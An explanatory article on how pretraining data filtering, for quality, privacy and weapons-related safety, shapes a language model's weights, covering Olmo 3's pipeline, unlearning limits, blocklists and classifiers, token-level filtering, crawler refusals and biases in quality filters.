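# How training data filtering becomes fixed in a model's weights and constrains what the model does later

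## From collected text to fixed weights

Training data filtering is the removal of selected text before a language model learns from it. A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. Developers filter mostly to remove spam, duplicates and private information. Some also filter for safety, for instance so that a model never learns the biology most useful for making a weapon.

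A filter, whatever its purpose, affects the finished model only through the weights. The model does not store its training text as separate files, and any passages it has memorised are encoded in the same weights that produce everything else it writes. A decision about what to include is therefore hard to revise once training has begun.

### From the web to a training mix

There is an unusually complete public account of the process for Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 published the training text and code along with the weights, so outsiders can follow the numbers from step to step.

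*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team filtered web pages from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, up to 31 December 2024. The snapshots contained 252.6 billion documents. The team first used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the total. The team then deduplicated the rest. They removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining pages, then near-copies, then long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion documents.

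The team sorted the remaining text into 24 topics and 20 quality grades and decided how much of each to use. It dropped the weakest text and repeated the best up to seven times (upsampling). The training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those collected. The loss of content was smaller than that ratio suggests, because deleting a duplicate leaves another copy behind. Still, most of what a crawler collects never reaches the model, and almost none of it is removed for safety reasons. Academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles brought the mix to 5.93 trillion tokens.

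Ai2 used its own crawler to collect the academic papers. The crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone, and did not bypass paywalls. It fetched 238 million PDF files, of which 108 million passed the later checks. One check was for personal information. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, so the team considered whether each type of document was meant for the public, and kept the papers but removed the statements.

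A text can thus be missing from the mix for different reasons. The team collected the bank statements, examined them and filtered them out, but it never collected the articles behind paywalls or web pages first published in 2025. It makes no difference to the weights which reason applies, since no training step used the text in either case. However, a developer can keep a log of what the filter removed and why, but not of documents it never collected. The facts in a missing document may still appear in another text that was included.

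### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from the large general mix. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining follows, with a smaller amount of more specialised or higher-quality text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second, and other researchers call the same stage annealing. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. The team then trained the model on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on its size, to help it handle long documents.

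The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Ai2 did that in post-training. It first used supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example prompts and answers. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, before release, it applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. The base model took about 47 of the roughly 56 days needed to train the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model on a cluster of 1,024 processors. The recipe has changed little since. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the five small Olmicro models it released on 30 November 2026 went through the same three stages of base training.

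Each training stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so a passage filtered out of the web crawl can still affect the model if it appears in a later stage's data. It can return in many ways, including through text generated by other models that were trained on it. More than half of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens came from sources that Ai2 labels synthetic, such as model-generated exercises and worked reasoning.

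### What one training step does

Before training, the weights are random numbers. The training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each token from the tokens before it, and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. For a single token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The program averages this over the batch and then changes every weight slightly:

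w′ = w − η ∇L(w; x)

Here w denotes the weights before the step, w′ the weights after it, x the current batch of text, and L(w; x) the loss on that text with weights w. The gradient, ∇L, contains a number for each weight that measures how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the length of the step. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers use refined versions of this rule, many of which also keep running averages of past gradients.

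A filter enters the formula only at x, so text it has removed never supplies a gradient. The old weights appear twice, as the starting point of the step and inside the gradient, because the loss depends on how well the model already predicts the text. The same page changes the weights a lot if the model predicts it poorly, but very little if the model already predicts it well. A document's effect therefore depends on all the training before it, and the effect of later documents depends in turn on that document.

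### Why a document cannot be subtracted

Some simpler models allow a document's influence to be removed completely. One example is a model that consists only of counts of word pairs. Suppose that in its training text the word "cell" is followed six times by "wall" and four times by "phone", so the model gives "wall" a probability of 0.6 after "cell". If the owner of a document that contained two of the "cell phone" pairs wants it removed, subtracting its counts leaves six and two, and the probability of "wall" becomes 0.75. The result is the same model that training without the document would have produced.

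*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) presents a general method for removing a sample's influence from a trained model. If a learning procedure depends on its data only through a small number of sums, an operator can subtract the sample from those sums and recompute the model. For one detector of malicious code, this took less than a second, compared with over a day for retraining without the bad sample.

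Gradient training does not have this property, as a model with a single weight can show. Suppose each document is a number, the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and that number, and the learning rate is one half. Each step then moves the weight halfway towards the current document. Starting from 0, document A, with the value 4, moves the weight to 2, and document B, with the value 10, then moves it to 6. Training on B alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 5, but subtracting the 2 that A added leaves 4. The results differ because B's step was computed from a weight that A had already moved.

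The correction is easy to work out for one weight and two documents, but nobody has an efficient way to do it for billions of weights and trillions of tokens. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the reasons removal is hard, along with the randomness of training, which gives different weights on every run even with the same data. By the paper's standard, removal succeeds only if each possible resulting model is as probable as it would be if the data had never been used. Researchers have also tried plain subtraction, which they call "amnesiac unlearning". It gives only approximate guarantees, as *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out, for the reason the one-weight model illustrates.

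Exact removal means training again without the document, either from the beginning or from a saved copy of the weights that predates it. Ai2 released 1,707 saved copies for Olmicro, most of them 1,000 steps apart. But going back to one discards all the training that came after it, and a document that the developer repeated several times probably first appeared early in the run. Bourtoule and colleagues tried to reduce the retraining needed by splitting the data into portions, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions, so that a deletion affects only one model. On a simple task with shopping records, this made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On ImageNet photographs, removal was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, though starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two. Developers normally pretrain a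 large language model in one long run over a single mix of data, without dividing it this way.

### Measuring what a filter did

Since nobody can read a filter's influence off the weights, researchers measure it by comparison. They train two models that differ only in whether the filter was applied, and test both on text about the subject in question. The effect of the filter is a difference in loss:

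effect on a subject = loss of the filtered model − loss of the unfiltered model

A positive number means the filtered model predicts the subject worse than its twin. For example, if the filtered model has a loss of 2.5 on medical text and its twin has a loss of 2.2, the effect is 0.3, and the filtered model typically gives the correct next token about three quarters of the probability its twin does.

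Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one shows the effect of filtering only to the extent that the two models otherwise match. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out biology relevant to weapons. They gave all their models the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and trained each on a total of 550 billion tokens. Because filtering had shrunk the data, the filtered models went through theirs slightly more than once to reach that total. If they had trained for less time instead, some of the gap between the models would have come from the shorter training.

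Evaluating a filter also requires testing the model on subjects it should still learn (the retained domain), as well as on the subject the filter is meant to remove (the target domain). Otherwise, a filter that ruined the whole model would count as a success. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the target. They measured loss separately on medical articles, biology (where damage to neighbouring knowledge should appear first), and unrelated academic writing. They also tested their largest models on exam questions, because loss is only a proxy for what a model can do.

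Such twins are expensive. The Olmo 3 team put the computing cost of its 32-billion-weight model at about $2.75 million, and an unfiltered twin would cost about as much again, so most of the evidence on filtering comes from small models. Rathi and Radford's models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and applying such results to a much larger model requires extrapolation.

### Three senses of "fixed"

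When people call a model's weights fixed, they may mean any of three things, and the differences matter for what filtering can achieve.

A model's weights do not change while it is in use. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), companies train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and conversations with users do not change the weights, which stay the same until they release a new version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that an assistant that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. Similarly, a search tool can give the model a fact that a filter removed from its training data, and the model can use that fact without any change to its weights.

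Developers choose to freeze a model's weights, though, and could stop doing so. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys research methods that update a model while it is running, including one that trains the model on a long document as the text arrives. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Liu gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers. The model edited its weights without gradient steps, and its accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. If a deployed system learned this way, a record of the original filtering would describe only its starting point.

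The weights are also fixed in the sense that an operator can't delete an individual document from them. An operator can erase a note from an assistant's memory or a file from its search index, but the weights have no separate entry for each document, as the one-weight model shows. Text that a filter removed also leaves no identifiable gap in the weights.

Finally, the weights are fixed only until someone trains them further. The same update formula works on a finished model, so anyone who has the weights, suitable text and enough computing power can train it on the subject that a filter removed. How well filtering works as a safeguard therefore depends largely on how much text and computation that training takes.

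### Who holds the weights

Who can retrain a model depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall the copies or watch how people use them, so any protection must already be in the weights at release. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's machines and users send requests to its service. The company can check both the requests and the answers, and it can replace the model when it finds a fault. O'Brien and colleagues studied filtering mainly for open-weight models, which lack these later safeguards.

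Many open-weight releases omit the filtering procedure and the list of rejected sources, as *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) observes. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined what developers disclose about pretraining and included 27 entries for open-weight models. For 23 of these, the developer stated how much data it had used. For five, it explained how it had acquired the data. None of the 27 had an adequate breakdown of the data by subject. Someone who downloads such a model can test and retrain it, but usually cannot look up what data its developer excluded.

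## How developers decide which text to remove

A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model therefore needs a program to score each document, and must choose which scores lead to removal. O'Brien and colleagues published an unusually detailed description of their procedure for filtering out text on weapons-related biology, along with the code.

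### The blocklist

The team started with about 410 million English web documents. It looked for "proxy" knowledge rather than working instructions for weapons. Proxy knowledge is biology that is harmless in itself but that someone would need to understand before attempting a weapon. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, covers this knowledge with questions on topics such as virology and bioterrorism. The test's creators had also collected 24,453 research papers on its topics and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples to work from.

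The first stage of the filter was a blocklist. The team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the hazardous papers and pick out scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. The model then rechecked the terms to confirm that each was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, keeping a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences.

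This left 6,178 terms. Some are specialised, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", appear in a lot of harmless writing, so the filter flagged a document only if it contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed immediately. Searching for fixed strings takes little compute and needs no AI model.

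The version the team called the strong filter removed every document the blocklist flagged. This eliminated 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the midtraining documents.

### The classifier and its threshold

To filter more carefully, the team passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. For the classifier, they trained ModernBERT-Large, which is far smaller than a modern assistant, on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the labelled examples were scientific papers, but the web also contains news stories, lecture notes and exam questions. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those styles and had Llama label about 75,000 of the web pages the blocklist had flagged.

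The classifier gave each document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removed documents that scored above a threshold. If a document was too long for the classifier to process at once, the team split it into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The team chose a threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. At that threshold, the filter removed even documents that the classifier scored as very unlikely to contain the targeted content. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2% of the midtraining documents and less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

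The team's "weak filter" used only the blocklist in pretraining and added the classifier in midtraining. The team then replaced the removed midtraining data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Without these replacements, the filtered model would have trained on less science of every kind, which might have explained any weakness in biology. However, a hazardous document that the classifier wrongly cleared could end up among the replacements.

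The version that used the classifier in both stages required the most computation, adding 0.83% to the amount needed to train the model. About two thirds of that addition came from having Llama write and label examples, and the rest from training and running the classifier. Filtering took a larger share of processor time, running for about a day and a half on 80 processors, compared with five days on 128 to train one model. But a developer can reuse the filtered data for many models.

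### Precision, recall and F1

A filter can miss a hazardous document or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines a filter's precision and recall into a single score from 0 to 1. The score lies closer to the lower of the two, so a filter can't earn a high F1 by flagging everything. On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the Deep Ignorance blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision, for an F1 of 0.61. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use these figures to illustrate what they consider an inevitable trade-off, in which developers either keep some dangerous text or throw away useful text.

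Adding a classifier after a blocklist raises precision but can't raise recall, because the classifier runs only on documents the blocklist has flagged. If the blocklist catches 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier confirms 95% of those, together they catch about 93%.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they read samples of what the weak filter removed. The samples included a Wikipedia page on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET code from copying. They concluded that their filters probably had high false-positive rates.

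### Why rare subjects are costly to filter

Most of these errors occur because the target text is rare. Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, of which 1 in 1,000, or 400,000, are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents removes 380,000 and leaves 20,000. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 399.6 million harmless documents, it removes about 8 million of them, so only about one in 22 of the removed documents is hazardous.

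On a test set in which half the documents were hazardous, the same filter would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of about 0.96. On the corpus, its precision is under 5% and its F1 is 0.09, although it catches the same proportion of hazardous documents and wrongly flags the same proportion of harmless ones. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows how common the target was in the test set. In the Deep Ignorance test set, more than a third of the documents were hazardous. If the true share in the web corpus were 1 in 1,000, at most one in 84 of the documents that the blocklist removed from pretraining would have been hazardous.

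Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The table extends the example to a higher and a lower threshold, using invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 80,000 | 0.8 million |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 20,000 | 8 million |
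| Low | 99% | 10% | 4,000 | 40 million |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes about 120 harmless documents for each extra hazardous one. Lowering it from middle to low removes about 2,000 for each. The ratio rises because the last few hazardous documents look the most like harmless text.

How much harmless text is worth discarding depends on how much a model learns from the unwanted text that filtering misses. Shilov and colleagues tried to filter the Spanish out of a set of simple English and Spanish stories used to train small models, and found that filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories slipped through. O'Brien and colleagues found that discarding a lot of harmless text did little damage to general abilities in their experiments, and they came to see underfiltering as a more common concern than overfiltering. Both results favour a low threshold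 for removing text, at least for developers who have text to spare.

Some researchers instead decide in advance how much text to remove. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ranked documents by their medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. The number of medical documents that remain still depends on how accurate the ranking is.

### When the best classifier made a worse filter

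Researchers at Anthropic compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried six classifiers:

- a small language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text;
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions (a "constitution") describing what to flag;
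- the same large model with a second constitution that concentrated on a different aspect of these weapons;
- a comparison of two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, which flagged a document if the specialised model predicted it much better than the ordinary one did;
- a simple program that learned which words and word pairs are typical of harmful text;
- a search for names from a list of dangerous items, which scored a document by how densely they occurred.

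The team had no labelled web pages for testing these classifiers, so it made its own documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark family that includes WMDP-Bio. The large model with the first constitution scored best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. The team ran the small model over the whole pretraining corpus because the large one would have cost too much.

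The team then tried adding the large model as a second step after the small one, and pretrained models from scratch on the filtered data. Models trained with the two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter, even though the test scores had suggested that the second step would improve the filter. The small classifier alone reduced hazardous knowledge, so the team chose it. Adding the list of names to it brought no consistent benefit.

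Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real web pages may differ too much from the synthetic documents for the test scores to carry over, a problem known as distribution shift. Harm may also be hard to define in written instructions, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn unstated distinctions from examples. They did not test either explanation separately. The first is plausible because telling Claude's answers to dangerous questions from its answers to exam questions is much simpler than sorting web pages.

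The team also read samples of the flagged text, and they matched what the team wanted to remove. Reading flagged text can confirm a filter's precision but doesn't reveal text the filter missed. The team discovered the problem with the two-step filter only after training models on the filtered data, which few developers can do for every filter they consider.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

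A document filter must keep or discard each document whole. If 50 of an article's 1,000 tokens are medical, a filter aimed at medicine must either keep those 50 or discard the other 950 with them. Rathi and Radford point out that models can learn from such short passages. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some basic French from occasional scraps in its English training documents.

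Their alternative is to filter individual tokens, which they tried in two ways. The simpler is to mask the loss. Leaving out the averaging, the loss on a document becomes

L(w; x) = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to token xₜ after reading the tokens before it, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Training then never rewards the model for predicting a medical word. But the model still reads the word as context. In "the doctor prescribed amoxicillin for the infection", it gets no practice in predicting "amoxicillin" but does see it when predicting "for", and it may learn something about the word that way.

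The second method also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word. But the model then learns from sentences with missing words.

Either method needs a label for every token, and there are too many tokens to label by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. Theirs was made for Google's Gemma 2 model and had about 16,000 features. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature and another picked out the medical ones. After Rathi and Radford discarded the features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.

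They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features far more strongly than average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, repeating this until no more tokens qualified, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can count as medical, not just "catheter".

This was too slow for an entire pretraining corpus, so they labelled a sample and trained a much faster classifier on it. They built the classifier on a model that reads text in both directions, because a word such as "virus" may refer to a disease or to malware depending on what comes after it. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web documents, compared with 0.81 for one built on ModernBERT-Large.

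The document classifier had a higher F1 score than the token classifier, at 0.94, but it made a worse filter. The researchers used each method to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data, then trained models on what remained. When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less. The two F1 scores are for different tasks, and even a perfect document classifier would discard the harmless parts of every page it removed.

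Token filters are still sensitive to mistakes. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, a small increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text partly made up for a poor classifier, because a filter that removes too much still removes a larger share of the target text than of other text. A large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains, though more aggressive filters made models worse in general. The labels don't have to be very detailed, since classifiers trained only on labels for whole documents produced token filters that were only slightly less effective.

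### Who decides what counts as harmful

Each of these filters depends on someone's definition of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from the WMDP-Bio benchmark, and acknowledge that they did not attempt the harder task of defining a boundary for real use. The benchmark's papers supplied the blocklist terms and much of the classifier's training data, and some of those papers were also the source of the test questions. A low score on the test therefore shows that the filter removed what the benchmark's makers had in mind, but it is weaker evidence that the filter removed what would help an attacker.

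Commercial developers define for themselves which text to remove. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing the model's weights. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By that standard, the text a developer should remove depends on what other companies have already released. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

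The tools that remove text about weapons can also remove other kinds of text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment techniques, points out that a keyword filter can remove particular facts or historical events, while a model-based filter can remove a viewpoint.

Even developers who define a topic in good faith must choose how broadly to filter it. Shilov and colleagues tried two ways of removing biology from Wikipedia data. One filter removed only the articles classed as biology, which left in the biology that appears in medical articles. The other also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, including a good deal of chemistry that has nothing to do with living things.

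Rathi and Radford want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, but they train their classifier to find text about medicine. Some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge, and their classifier would miss it.

### Borderline documents

The hardest cases are dual-use documents, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A paper on how viruses escape the immune system may help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. A company that answers users' questions through its own service can decide case by case, considering who is asking and why, but developers who filter training data have to decide once for every future user, before the model exists.

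Changing the filter's threshold after training changes the training data but not the existing weights. If the developer decides that it removed too much text, it can train the model further on what was missing. Rathi and Radford suggest doing this to make a fully capable version for trusted users, and expect it to be reasonably efficient for the developer. If the developer decides that it removed too little, the mistake is harder to correct, because removing the extra text's influence exactly requires retraining from an earlier copy of the weights.

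A developer could train a differently filtered model for each group of users rather than choose one filter for everyone, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls this prohibitively expensive. The paper proposes adding modules to one model and directing what the model learns about each sensitive subject into its own module. The developer can then, for example, switch off the virology module for most users and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. In a test with five combinations of abilities, this cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models. Shilov and colleagues tested a related method that reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject and erases that part after training. It worked better than filtering when some hazardous documents were unlabelled, because much of what the model learned from them still ended up in the reserved part.

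Both methods let the developer decide later who gets an ability, but they still need labels for at least some of the text before training starts. To make those labels, someone has to decide which text counts as virology and which as ordinary biology.

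## Text left out without a safety decision

Safety filters remove little of the text that is missing from a model's training data. More often, a crawler never fetched the page, its owner refused access, a program scored it as low quality, or its author wrote it after data collection ended.

### Pages the crawler never fetched

Common Crawl, the archive that supplied Olmo 3's web text, publishes a snapshot of two to three billion web addresses about once a month. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler did not fetch. Using several corpora does little to help, because most open training corpora start from Common Crawl. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, describes its English web datasets as partly overlapping subsets of the archive.

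Common Crawl's crawler has a limited budget, so it chooses which hosts (roughly, websites) to visit, and how many pages to take from each, mainly by how central the host is in the network of links between sites. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) tested whether this favours useful text. For 5.7 million hosts in an early 2024 crawl, Ostendorff compared the share of known pages that the crawler had fetched with the share of fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter, and found almost no correlation (−0.08). Ostendorff also estimated that each of six crawls missed tens of millions of good pages whose addresses the crawler already knew, assuming that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. Many of these pages belonged to national and regional news publishers and to scholarly repositories.

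Common Crawl aims to sample the web broadly, not to supply training data. A crawler built for training could sample three pages from each host and then fetch more from the hosts that score well. In Ostendorff's simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as treating every host equally. But if the scoring program scored a language or style of writing too low, the crawler would never collect most of that text, and nobody could check the rejected pages later.

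### Sites that refuse crawlers

In August 2023 OpenAI announced that website owners could use robots.txt to block GPTBot, the crawler that collects its training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites two years later. They found that 10.6% blocked GPTBot completely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most visited, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. They also examined 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating site had assessed for accuracy and political leaning.

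| News outlets | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Businesses with something to sell have less reason to block training crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that only 18 of 569 young software and finance companies blocked them. Its authors sell services that measure how visible companies are in AI answers.

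Refusals could therefore leave a corpus with a smaller share of careful journalism and a larger share of partisan writing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found such a shift in FineWeb, a widely used English corpus made from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose by 12%. They do not claim that refusals caused this. They also looked for a decline in FineWeb's educational quality and found a slight improvement instead.

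Text can remain in training data even if the site's owner refuses crawling. Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, and *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that crawlers complied less with stricter instructions. Even a compliant crawler checks the file only when it visits, so copies from earlier visits stay in the archive. Over 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that now block Common Crawl. Many owners restrict copying only in their terms of service. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent standard, such terms covered 45% of C4, an older web corpus, while robots.txt restrictions covered just over 5% of the tokens in the corpora that the same researchers studied.

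### Languages with little text online

About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, a far larger share than the proportion of people who use the language. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) attributes this partly to the internet's early growth in English-speaking countries. The crawler also runs from the United States, so some sites may send it their English version. The gap is wider in finished corpora. FineWeb has 15 trillion English tokens, while its multilingual companion has 35 billion Romanian words, according to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025).

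English speakers are unevenly represented too. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a dataset Google researchers made from one Common Crawl snapshot. They estimated that 51.3% of its pages came from servers in the United States. India, which has the second-largest number of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Server location is a rough guide to where a site is from, since many sites rent servers abroad.

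Quality filters can behave erratically outside the language they were built for. Ostendorff tested two filters trained on English. One gave the typical English host a score of 0.0005 and the typical non-English host 0.29, while the other gave English the higher score, 0.49 to 0.37. Filters built for the language being filtered also give different results. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) applied two to the same Arabic web text, and one kept 170.6 billion words while the other kept 136.9 billion. The model trained on the smaller set did better on ten tests, so discarding text can be worthwhile even in a language with less text.

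### How a quality filter works

The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shows the basic method. OpenAI collected examples of text it considered good, namely Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. It then trained a classifier to tell these from random Common Crawl pages. The classifier counts words and short phrases, and gives document d the score

score(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σ aᵢ nᵢ(d)

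Here nᵢ(d) is how often phrase i occurs in the document, b is a constant, and aᵢ is a number the classifier learns for that phrase. aᵢ is positive for phrases typical of the good collection and negative for phrases typical of random pages. The score is the estimated probability that the document came from the good collection, so it measures resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular links, not whether the document is true or useful.

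Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Doubling local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point higher score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter scored reliable and unreliable news sources about the same, and it rated Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry below fan fiction.

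C4's makers used a cruder method, discarding every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues compared versions of the corpus with and without this step. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% in white-aligned English. The dialect labels are approximate because they come from a program trained on tweets.

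More recent corpora have the same imbalance. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 of them for African American Language, their term for the variety. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general corpora, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. The true shares are probably lower, since native speakers who checked a sample from C4 found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts. Thirteen of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to remove African American Language than white mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, so a formal reference text does not always produce this bias.

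FineWeb-Edu's makers had a language model grade pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the grades. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that keeping pages with a grade of at least 3 cut FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A minimum of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, a difference of 4.1 trillion tokens, which is about two thirds the size of Olmo 3's whole pretraining mix.

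The choice of filter also affects what a model is good at. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on the same amount of DCLM, a corpus with more conversational text. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on school and exam questions, while the DCLM models did better on everyday common sense. The SmolLM2 team mixed the two corpora to get most of both benefits.

### The collection cutoff

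A training set excludes everything written after the developer stops collecting text, whatever the subject. The text it does include varies widely in age. C4's snapshot dates from April 2019, and Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of its pages were from 2011 or later and that some were 10 to 20 years old at the time.

Training data tends to cover the last months before a cutoff thinly, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. Publishers that block crawlers may reduce coverage of recent news further. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, has noticeably fewer articles per month from mid-2023, around the time publishers began blocking crawlers. *Infini-News* does not claim that the blocking caused the drop.

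A model can have some information about the period after its cutoff. Text from 2024, for example, included the date of the next American presidential inauguration and the path of the August 2026 solar eclipse. The model can also extrapolate a trend or make a forecast, but it has no information about how an uncertain event turned out unless it receives newer text in a later training stage or through a search tool. Later stages may use newer text on only some subjects, so a model can be more up to date on one subject than another.

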